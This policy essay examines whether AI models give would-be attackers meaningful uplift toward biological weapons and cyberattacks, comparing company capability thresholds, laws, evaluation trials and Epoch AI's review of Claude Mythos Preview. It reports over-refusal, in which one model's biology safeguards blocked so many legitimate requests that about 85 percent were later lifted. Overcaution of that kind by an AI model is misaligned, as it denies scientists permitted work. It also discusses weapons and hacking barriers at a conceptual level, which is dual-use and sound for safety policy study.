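A skill that can be learned only through practice can still be common. Touch-typing is one example, and millions of people can do it. The need for practice is reassuring only if the practice takes very long, requires a teacher or is likely to attract attention. Jia and colleagues have given good reasons to doubt that learning the basic techniques takes years. They have less evidence that a person working alone and in secret could learn to combine them.

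### Whether AI supplies only explicit knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley criticizes analysts for defining tacit knowledge as a set of tips that a better tool could write down. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which presents a test of what models know about weapons, is an example. It counts the knowledge needed to troubleshoot an experiment as a type of tacit knowledge. It accepts that materials and equipment might be harder to get than knowledge, but says automation and outsourcing could weaken those barriers.

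She grants that scientists put some tacit knowledge into words when they work side by side and talk, but argues that interviewing every expert separately would still miss their team's communal knowledge. Jia and colleagues define tacit knowledge as something "individuals possess", and suggest that a team's knowledge may in principle consist of unwritten advice and bodily skill. They disagree with her about whether a team knows more than its members do. This matters a great deal for copying a Soviet weapon, but less for two or three people who develop their own way of working.

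Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* also supports the premise, although it is about using AI to detect weapons programmes. Vogel argues that AI can work only with information that someone can quantify or codify, so it is no use for judging the tacit side of weapons work.

Jasper Götting of SecureBio offered a different view after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the Virology Capabilities Test. Götting suggested to the publication Transformer that people call some knowledge tacit because they need years of experience to connect so many separate facts and keep them in mind, whereas a model does not. If so, some apparent intuition is a large amount of explicit knowledge, which a model can supply. This could explain expert judgement about what went wrong in an experiment, but not manual skill.

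The sceptics' argument is harder to defend for skills that involve recognising things by sight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that biologists say their cells look happy but can't explain what that means. Asked about a machine that could tell healthy cells from unhealthy ones, she doubted that anyone could build one, because it would have to contain tacit knowledge. The models' later success on the virology test, which has many picture questions, is some evidence against that view, although someone still has to take a useful picture and act on the answer.

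### Bad advice and novices who can't recognise it

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's other objection is that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a project depends on *n* pieces of advice, each correct with probability *a*, and the user catches a share *c* of the errors. If the errors are independent, then

chance that no error gets through = (1 − (1 − a)(1 − c))ⁿ

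The table uses invented numbers for a project that depends on 20 pieces of advice.

| Advice that is correct | Novice who catches no errors | Trained user who catches four in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 67% |
| 99% | 82% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.6% |

Being able to spot errors makes a user more than five times as likely to avoid them all with the worst of these advisers, but makes almost no difference with the best. The objection was therefore strong against the models of 2025, but it gets weaker as models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they had improved by 2026.

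But the table leaves out local conditions. A model could give advice that is correct for most laboratories but wrong for the novice's, because the novice didn't mention something about the water or the equipment. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects this to happen often. This problem is also harder to fix by training a better model, since the missing fact is specific to that laboratory and isn't in the training data.

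The reanalysis of Active Site's trial also shows a gap in the argument. The novices whose plans couldn't work lacked explicit knowledge, and better advice might have got some of them past the point where they failed. So even if AI supplies only explicit knowledge, it doesn't follow that AI adds little.

### Coaching through pictures and live dialogue

AI might also help people acquire tacit skill even if it has none itself. Learner drivers develop a feel for the clutch through practice, but they develop it sooner when an instructor tells them about each mistake. A model that responds to a novice's pictures and questions during the work could speed up learning in a similar way, using only words.

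Olvera writes that AI systems can already give real-time feedback on video of laboratory work, but cites no study of whether the feedback helps. The bench trials provide little evidence either, partly because many of Active Site's participants never uploaded a picture.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably doubt that this kind of coaching can replace a colleague. In her account, experts pass on skill during months of working side by side, often without either person noticing what the learner has picked up. A model can correct only what the camera shows or the user describes, so it would miss a faint smell or a hand pressing too hard. This limits what a model could teach, but coaching might still help with the basic techniques that Jia and colleagues have in mind.

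### Automated laboratories

Tacit knowledge can affect people who don't have it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* traces the concept to the economist Friedrich Hayek as well as to Polanyi. Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices reflect local knowledge that buyers and sellers can't fully put into words. A shopper can respond to a rise in tomato prices without knowing what the farmers know. Black-boxing is similar, since the user of a machine relies on its builders' skill.

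In 2026 scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. The demonstrations included improving DNA synthesis and storing a digital message in DNA, then reading it back (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*).

People still did a good deal of the work. They built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner concludes that the experiments don't establish that novices could do anything dangerous or measure how much help they would get.

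Even so, AutoDNA challenges the argument from skill, which assumes that whoever wants a result must also have the skill to produce it. The experiments still took skill, people still acquired it through practice, and the AI agents still worked with explicit instructions. But the person who requested an experiment needed little of that skill, because an automated laboratory lets someone get a result without being able to produce it themselves.

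In the Hear This Idea interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied to an earlier form of this point. A former student of hers had studied PCR machines and found that they automated only the temperature changes, and that people still had to solve the problems the machines created. She also recalled that Libya had bought uranium enrichment equipment but left it in the crates because nobody knew how to use it. Olvera similarly notes that today's automated laboratories need experts to recalibrate them for each new kind of work. But even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer.

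If that happens, access to the laboratory will matter more than skill, and the laboratory's operators can control access. AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before running them. Turner points out that this catches mistakes but not misuse, and recommends that operators screen proposed experiments, restrict access and record who authorised the work. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, agreed that the laboratory would need its own biosecurity plan, including points where a person must give approval. Olvera expects that no legitimate automated laboratory would turn DNA into a living pathogen, but adds that the rules to ensure this aren't in place yet. Someone has to build and maintain these controls, whereas the need for manual skill is a barrier that exists without anyone's effort.

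### Three words with different meanings

Much of the dispute comes from using the same words for different things.

| Word | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley | Her critics |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Skill that people can't put into words, held by individuals, teams and organisations | For Jia and colleagues, a range from basic technique to expert judgement; for Brent and McKelvey, abilities that a model might describe one by one |
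| Novice | Someone who can't judge a model's advice | Someone with no laboratory experience at the start, who may train for weeks or months |
| Weapon | An agent that has been through processing, larger-scale production and testing, with a means of spreading it | Mainly the pathogen itself |

The argument works only if "tacit" has the same meaning throughout. If it means "impossible to put into words", then by definition a chatbot can't send tacit knowledge as text, but it is uncertain how much of that knowledge an attacker needs. If it also covers unwritten tips, an attacker almost certainly needs some tacit knowledge, but models have already supplied knowledge of this kind. The argument looks stronger than it is when a reader takes the broad meaning in the first premise and the strict one in the third.

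Some of the claims stop conflicting once "novice" and "weapon" are defined. An absolute beginner probably couldn't reproduce the Soviet anthrax weapon made at Stepnogorsk, but could probably learn basic laboratory techniques in weeks. The conclusion also applies only to novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about trained people, such as a disgruntled virologist, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose failed experiments.

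The remaining disagreement is about adapting a protocol to local conditions. Jia and colleagues estimate that learning to do this takes months to years, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would probably agree. But she thinks everyone who uses a protocol in a new place has to adapt it, while they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Her best evidence comes from large state programmes and a demanding virus experiment, and theirs comes from common techniques, which manufacturers and teachers have spent decades making reliable. Neither set of evidence shows what a beginner would need for the simplest complete route. A beginner would also have to join the stages together, which would be a problem even if every protocol worked at the first attempt.

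### What would change their minds

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has asked the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health to work with scientists who use AI in real experiments and find out what it can and can't do for them. This would be useful, but it would teach us more about experts than about novices. A better test of her view would have beginners learn a harmless procedure with an AI coach and no human teacher, then repeat it in a second laboratory with different equipment. The Belgian visitor to the New York poliovirus laboratory couldn't manage such a move after a year of expert training. If most of the beginners could, she would have good reason to think AI can help people adapt to local conditions.

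SecureBio's view would be hard to defend if novices with a correct plan, a good model and six months still mostly failed at the bench. In Active Site's shorter trial, most people with models and a workable plan didn't finish the DNA task. If a longer trial gave much the same result, the estimates of weeks to months would look too low. That result would also count against Brent and McKelvey, who expect motivated people to succeed once they have accurate guidance. For automated laboratories, Turner recommends testing what users can do with the complete system, including whether the system detects a prohibited request before running it.

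Either result could soon be out of date. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, where one said that the research then shaping policy had tested models from 2022. The federation warned against assuming that impressive answers translate into real ability, or that today's bottlenecks will last.

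## Uplift in company thresholds and in law

Companies and governments wrote uplift into their rules before anyone had established how much uplift AI models provide. They usually did so with a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023, that one company tried it that September, and that twelve developers later published their own.

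Most of these policies describe biological risk in nearly the same words. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that they typically base their thresholds on whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Despite the similar wording, companies differ on who gets the help, what those people could do without it, how much difference the model makes and what harm could follow.

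### The company thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* of April 2025, the threshold Google DeepMind (2025) adopted in September 2025, and the framework xAI (2026), the developer of Grok, put into effect in June 2026. The table takes OpenAI's wording from the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

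| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | How much help | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | None stated | "Significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist | A new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
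| OpenAI, "High" | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN | People with low to medium resources | None stated | Enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A set of reference attack scenarios |
| xAI, CBRN | Malicious actors | None stated | "Lower the barrier to entry" | Developing CBRN capabilities |

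Two of the five thresholds name a baseline, and both use a fixed year. A fixed baseline stops a company from approving a series of models on the grounds that each adds only a little to the one before. But it also makes testing harder as time passes, because researchers can't easily restrict a control group in 2026 to the internet as it was in 2021.

OpenAI's "novice" has some background in a relevant subject, so a biology graduate who had taken several laboratory courses would count. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, which would also cover a programmer who has never worked in a laboratory. The same model could help the biology graduate a great deal and the programmer hardly at all.

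Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause harm. Model tests can't measure that number, so applying this threshold also requires forecasting it.

The CBRN passage in xAI's framework describes a danger but gives no capability level at which it begins. The company's strategy is to identify "critical steps" in major risk scenarios, which it calls bottlenecks, and put several layers of safeguards around them. It says it tries to stop its models from helping malicious users get through these steps faster. The August 2025 version of the framework had the same strategy (xAI, 2025), and xAI had already warned in its February *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) that models might "help automate bottlenecks to weapons development".

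The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches "High" until it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At its upper level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### What earlier versions said

In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for known weapons covered models that could significantly assist people with basic technical backgrounds in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". The current version drops nuclear and radiological weapons and adds that the damage must be potentially catastrophic. It also replaces "or" with "and", so the model must help people make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. Read literally, this excludes a model that helps only with production, which the old wording covered. Anthropic may have meant "and" all along, since its *Activating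 AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the old definition in a footnote but uses "and" when explaining it.

The threshold for stronger attackers changed more. According to Anthropic's (2026) version history, the company added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with a threshold for models that could significantly help threat actors, such as teams backed by experts, towards causing harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic changed the threshold again in May 2026, saying the new wording would better track the threat it was concerned about.

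The test in the May version is whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that Anthropic regards as the main barrier to novel weapons. The model would have to let a well-funded team go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. This is the clearest use of the barrier concept in any of these policies, because it specifies the barrier, who faces it and what removing it would mean.

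Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter review of the company's August assessment, objects that the new threshold covers only this substitution and not other ways a model could help. A model might, for example, save years for a team that already has a leading specialist. Anthropic's June 2026 judgement that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers sounds close to the February wording, but a model can help a specialist greatly without being able to replace one. But the May version also lowered the amount of harm required, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, so it is stricter in one respect and looser in another.

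OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, had four levels of risk and put all CBRN weapons in one category. Its "medium" level covered models that made experts better at creating known threats. The 2025 version kept only the top two levels. "High" covers models that help novices create known threats. "Critical" covers models that help experts create highly dangerous new threats, or that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment. Neither definition mentions experts who get help with known threats, although safeguards meant for novices would presumably affect experts too.

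Google DeepMind began in May 2024 with separate thresholds for non-experts and experts. It later described attackers by their resources instead of their training. The change matters because a trained virologist may belong to a group with little money, and a rich group may have nobody who can judge a model's advice. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, for significant risks that could appear before a model reaches the main threshold.

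### Three legal definitions

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was an early attempt to put uplift into American federal policy. It defined a class of powerful models partly by their potential for "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards. Until officials wrote detailed criteria, companies' duty to report depended on how much computing power they used in training, which is much easier to measure than how far a model lowers the barrier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

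The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, signed that September, is binding on large developers.

| Text | Who gets help | Baseline | How much help | Towards what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Non-experts | None stated | "Substantially" lowers the barrier | Designing, making, acquiring or using CBRN weapons |
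| EU code, 2025 | Malicious actors | None stated | "Significantly" lowers barriers or increases the impact | CBRN attacks or accidents |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Anyone | Similar information already public | "Expert-level assistance" that materially contributes to the harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |

A model could substantially lower a barrier and still leave hardly anyone able to get over it, just as hardly anyone could climb a wall cut from ten metres to five. The American and European wordings could cover such a model. OpenAI's threshold would not, because it requires that the model's help enable novices to create the threat.

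The EU code covers malicious actors of any skill level, so unlike the American order it plainly includes help to experts. It also counts a model that makes an attack more harmful without making it easier. But it leaves each company to define its own measurable risk tiers and to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. xAI's framework cites the code as the source of some of its terms. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists tiers for the code's four main risks: CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

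In SB 53, "expert-level" describes the assistance, not the person who receives it. A model that diagnoses a failed experiment as well as a virologist could give expert-level assistance to someone unable to use it, which alone would be capability without uplift. The requirement that the model materially contribute to deaths, injuries or damage means that the effect of the assistance also matters, though what counts as material is open to dispute.

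SB 53 also excludes risk from information already public in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Gryphon's 2016 assessment used much the same rule, and the rule has the same weakness in SB 53. If a model gathers public facts from forty papers and explains them to a beginner, the law doesn't specify whether to compare the facts or the explanation with what was already public.

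SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their own thresholds. Like the EU code, it sets no level of biological ability above which a company may not release a model. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended keeping California's definition of catastrophic risk and suggested that capability thresholds might eventually make sense alongside thresholds based on training costs.

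Anthropic's scaling policy, however, uses "catastrophic risk" for threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves the statutory meaning to separate documents. An attack that killed 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic under California law and still fall far short of the company's own threshold for novel weapons. Someone who reads that a model poses little catastrophic risk needs to know which definition the writer is using.

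### The Claude Opus 4 decision

The planning trials of 2023 and 2024 asked whether anyone had shown that models gave uplift. The argument for releasing a model with ordinary safeguards then looked like this:

1. A model needs stronger safeguards only if evidence shows that it gives significant uplift.
2. The evidence does not show this.
3. Therefore the model does not need stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 took a different form:

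1. A model can do without stronger safeguards only if evidence shows that it does not give significant uplift.
2. The evidence does not show this.
3. Therefore the model needs stronger safeguards.

The two arguments can use the same evidence, such as Active Site's inconclusive laboratory trial. A company that requires proof of uplift would note that the trial did not show any, while one that requires uplift to be ruled out would note that models might still have doubled the novices' success rate.

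A criminal court acquits a defendant unless the prosecution proves guilt, while a medicines regulator normally keeps a new drug off the market until the manufacturer shows it is safe enough. Neither approach is always right, and the choice between them determines who bears the consequences when the evidence is poor.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, seven months before the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met this requirement in early 2025, though Anthropic warned that later models might not.

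Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on tests related to CBRN weapons, including tasks about acquiring a virus. Some outside experts who tested it reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which guard against misuse and theft of the model, so it applied them without determining that the model had crossed the threshold. It was still investigating, and said it might remove the protections if it found that the model was below the threshold.

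Anthropic called activating the ASL-3 protections a precaution. *Activating ASL3 protections* presents it as a choice that the company's policy allowed, but the same page states that a model also needs stronger protections if Anthropic has not determined that the model is sufficiently far below a threshold. On that reading, the policy required the protections.

Anthropic also had to rule out the next level up, level 4, and said that it had. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the company had promised in 2023 to define each level by the time it reached the one below, but had never publicly defined level 4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the levels now referred to sets of safeguards. In March 2025, Anthropic had formally dropped a related commitment to define the tests for the next level in advance. The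 objection is strong about the missing safeguards but weaker about the model's abilities, because Anthropic could compare Opus 4 with the threshold for state programmes already in the policy.

OpenAI soon took a similar approach, classifying ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as "High" in biology. NTI described this as a precautionary step. OpenAI's *Responding next frontier critical cyber capabilities* later used the phrase "cannot rule out" about a hacking threshold.

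### Proof of danger and proof of safety

A simple calculation shows when each standard makes sense. Let *q* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss that safeguards would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of applying them. The safeguards are worth having when

q × L > C, or q > C / L

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a 1 percent chance of danger is enough to justify them. Waiting to be 95 percent sure of the danger makes sense only if the safeguards cost almost as much as the harm. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, this favours requiring companies to rule out uplift.

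The calculation is less helpful when nobody can estimate *q*. Under a rule-out standard, a company that has tested a model well and found a 10 percent chance of danger would have to add safeguards, and so would a company that has run no tests, because neither can rule the danger out. The standard can therefore require safeguards just because a company knows too little about its model. It could do so for every new strong model as written tests stop distinguishing between them.

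Safeguards against uplift also hinder scientists. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests blocked on that model by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic considered most of the original blocks unnecessary.

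Requiring proof of uplift has a worse flaw, because the most convincing proof would be an attack. A laboratory trial is the next best evidence, but Active Site's trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared only in 2026, after companies had released newer models. A small trial will also miss most real effects, so under a proof standard, a company that tests badly or not at all has less reason to act than one that tests well.

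A rule-out standard gives a company reason to test carefully until its safeguards are in place, but less reason to finish the investigation afterward. Outside reviewers at MCNAIR note that Anthropic now treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic backgrounds make known weapons. The company moved from "cannot rule out" to this position without a bench trial showing that the models had this ability.

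By 2026 companies were also making arguments about what users could do with safeguards in place. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the model. The burden of proof still falls on the developer, but a model may now have the dangerous ability as long as the safeguards hold. The 2023 executive order, by contrast, covered such models regardless of their safeguards.

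Anthropic doesn't promise to meet all of its recommendations for the industry. The February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separated them from the company's own plans. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some commitments still apply whatever competitors do, including keeping at least the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

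Companies can also consider competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. Google DeepMind argues in its framework that releasing a model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but says it will acknowledge when the total risk is high. When the argument plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic also requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These requirements make the argument harder to use unnoticed, but they don't make the comparison with other models more accurate.

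### An argument for every stage

Because an attack fails if any stage fails, a company can argue that its model is safe by pointing to a single stage:

1. An attack succeeds only if the attacker completes every stage.
2. One of these stages stops nearly everyone.
3. The model gives no significant help with that stage.
4. Therefore the model adds no significant risk.

The premises support a weaker conclusion. The hard stage limits the overall chance of success, but help with the other stages can still make a very small chance several times larger. A company that argues this way should state how much the hard stage limits success, and for whom, because a stage that stops a novice may not stop an expert.

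The burden of proof makes a large difference. If critics must show that a model is dangerous, they need evidence about the whole pathway, and the developer can respond by pointing to one gap in it. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it has to establish that the gap exists and that the attacker can't close it with another tool or a hired specialist, or avoid it by taking a different route.

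The stage said to be the barrier to an attack has also changed over time. In 2023 OpenAI pointed to equipment and materials. In 2024 others argued that models offered no information beyond what was on the internet, and sceptics later relied more on laboratory skill. According to MCNAIR, Anthropic based its case that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons mostly on the model's failure to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice.

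Each of these arguments may have been right at the time. But a pathway has many stages, and a company that can choose among them after seeing the results will usually find one where its model is weak. The company would be more convincing if it named the stage before testing and said what result would make it drop the argument. Anthropic's current wording leaves plenty of room for choice, since it lists design, validation, formulation and dissemination as parts of the work that a model would have to make possible.

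xAI uses the stages to decide where to put safeguards, which doesn't depend on its model being weak. However, refusing to help with a critical step only takes away the model's contribution. It doesn't make the step harder than it was before AI. In the earlier example with four stages, a tool that doubled the chance of success at each one made an attack 16 times as likely to succeed. Perfectly blocking its help at the hardest stage would still leave the attack eight times as likely. Guarding critical steps works well only if most of the model's help is concentrated there, or if the safeguards cover the other stages too.

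After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic concluded that models could contribute to weapons work mostly by helping over long periods and many exchanges. It therefore aimed its 2025 safeguards at extended help beyond what was possible without language models, and did not try to block every commonly available fact. This fits the history of weapons programmes, in which people rarely lacked single facts.

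### Whether "significant" has a consistent meaning

None of the thresholds gives a number for "significant" or "meaningful" uplift. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies the term "significant capability uplift" to help for any actor developing and deploying CBRN weapons, so it does not specify the user's skill level either. Readers can also easily confuse "significant" with statistical significance, but an effect can be statistically significant in a large trial and still be too small to matter.

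If a model raises a group's chance of success from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 10,000, one assessor could call the fivefold increase significant, while another could call 8 more successes per 100,000 attempts insignificant. Both could defend their answer under most of the wordings in the tables. If last year's models had already raised the chance to 1 in 11,000, an assessor comparing the new model with its predecessors would find almost no uplift, while one using a 2021 baseline would find a lot.

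Companies largely admit that they rely on judgement. Google DeepMind says that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises it for depending on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

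MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, which is some evidence that people can agree in particular cases. But the review relied on Anthropic's own account, which may have drawn on fewer than ten experts and on only three for chemical weapons. It also found no sign that outsiders had assessed the model's chemical and biological abilities before release. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a separate group had tested the model without knowing Anthropic's conclusion.

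Courts can apply vague terms such as "reasonable" and "material" because they publish decisions that later judges can compare with new cases. Uplift thresholds have no such body of cases. Companies make most of the decisions themselves, using different baselines and partly secret evidence. So "significant uplift" can't yet be applied consistently across companies, although a single company could apply it fairly consistently if it kept the same users, tasks, baseline and measure from one model to the next.

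Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is worded more precisely, specifying the team's resources, the year of the baseline and the scale of the harm. But assessors still have to judge whether a model can replace a leading specialist, and the threshold gives them no test for that. Amazon's planning trial set in advance how much graders' scores had to rise for the uplift to count as "material". The cut-off, a tenth of the scale, was arbitrary, but another assessor applying it to the same scores would get the same answer.

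## Uplift and barriers applied to hacking and AI research

Several company policies that set thresholds for biological weapons also cover hacking, and some cover AI that speeds up AI research. Evaluators have applied the concepts of uplift and barriers to both fields, where the practical obstacles are very different from those in biology.

### Costly stages in a cyberattack

Computer-security specialists already had their own version of the acquisition pathway. A widely used model from the defence company Lockheed Martin divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to achieving the aim, such as stealing data. Defenders use it to decide where to interrupt an attacker.

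*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) adapts this model to AI. The researchers, a different group from the one that reanalysed Active Site's trial, studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack. For each type they looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that are especially hard for the attacker and so give the defender a better chance to intervene. They drew on records of real break-ins and asked experts how much time, effort and knowledge each stage had taken in past cases.

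Some researchers argue that the main danger of AI in hacking is that it could sharply cut the cost of the stages that once limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups. Statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods and services each year, and these researchers propose similarly tracking the cost of the same set of typical attacks as models improve.

The times taken by an attack's stages add up, whereas the chances in the product formula multiply. Suppose an attack has four stages that take a team 2, 40, 3 and 5 days. Halving the 40-day stage cuts the total from 50 days to 30, while making the other three stages instantaneous cuts it only to 40. A twofold improvement saves the most time at the slowest stage, so the bottleneck is a better guide to what a tool will change for time than for the chance of success.

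A team that works 300 days a year could run six attacks if each took 50 days, or ten if each took 30. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues call this gain "throughput uplift". They distinguish it from "capability uplift", which lets people carry out attacks they couldn't carry out before. The biological trials mostly looked for capability uplift, but a criminal who could already break into companies may do far more damage by working faster.

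They then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hardest, and they concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale. Google has long since replaced that model, and the conclusion is now out of date. They also criticized most other evaluations for concentrating on exploiting flaws and neglecting stages such as avoiding detection, where this model did comparatively well. That criticism may stay valid for longer. However, the model worked on the challenges alone, so its scores measure its own capability, and how much it would help a human attacker has to be inferred from them.

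### How hacking differs from making a weapon

A hacker needs computers and an internet connection, but no pathogen or fissile material. The difficulty of getting equipment and supplies, the barrier OpenAI stressed in 2023, therefore gives much less protection against hacking. The other things a hacker needs are mostly skill, time and knowledge, and a model can supply much of each.

Feedback is also much faster in hacking than in biology. A novice growing cells may wait days to learn that something went wrong, and still not know why. A program usually works or fails within seconds, and an attacker can often test it on a private copy of the target's software. This weakens Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that novices can't recognise bad advice, because they can catch some of it by running the code. Fast feedback helps less against a live target, where a failed attempt may alert the defender.

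Evaluators can't safely test whether a model could take a biological weapon from idea to use, but they can safely test a whole cyberattack on a simulated computer network. The UK's AI Security Institute builds such networks and has a model find and complete the whole attack path by itself. This tests whether the model can join the stages of an attack together, which biological evaluations hardly test. The institute reported significant improvement on these multi-step simulations in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The simulations are still simpler than an attack on a real company's network.

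Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack, and defenders need 14 days to repair it, so the repair arrives in time. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 3 days, they have an 11-day opening. If it also cuts the defenders' time to 2 days, the opening disappears, although the attackers' uplift is the same. A test of attackers alone would give the same result in both of these cases. Biology also has defenders, but a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than most software repairs.

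### The review of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in both finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their own programs. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and treats finding a vulnerability and exploiting it as separate skills, because an attacker needs both. A tool might help much more with one than the other.

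Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploiting flaws into an index and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had been comparing GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. The models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests, which hid the difference between them.

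The baseline here is the model that people would have expected by that date, rather than the previous model or a world without AI. If the trend would have produced the same ability seven months later, Mythos Preview gave defenders seven fewer months to prepare. This comparison is useful for describing a sudden jump, but it doesn't measure how much AI had added to attackers' abilities before then.

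The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret because no public test still left room for higher scores. Epoch AI therefore counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and in May 2026 the number was about 3.6 times the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so organisations were probably searching much harder. If their spending on searches also grew by a factor of 3.6, they were finding no more flaws per dollar than before.

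Even then, the new model could still be better, since people tend to find the easy flaws first and each further one takes more work. A fair comparison would give an old model and a new one the same budget and code.

The curl project, a widely used and heavily checked code library, offers a rough substitute. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI inferred that older models were already very good at finding flaws. But curl may also have had few flaws left, in which case no tool could have shown an advantage. Anthropic's small laboratory pilot had the same problem, because everyone did well with or without Claude.

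Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious. Fewer false alarms could save a lot of checking time. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check each report, and a program contains 20 real flaws. A tool that finds them all in 100 reports creates 200 hours of checking, while one that finds them all in 25 reports creates 50. A count of discoveries would miss this difference because both tools find the same flaws.

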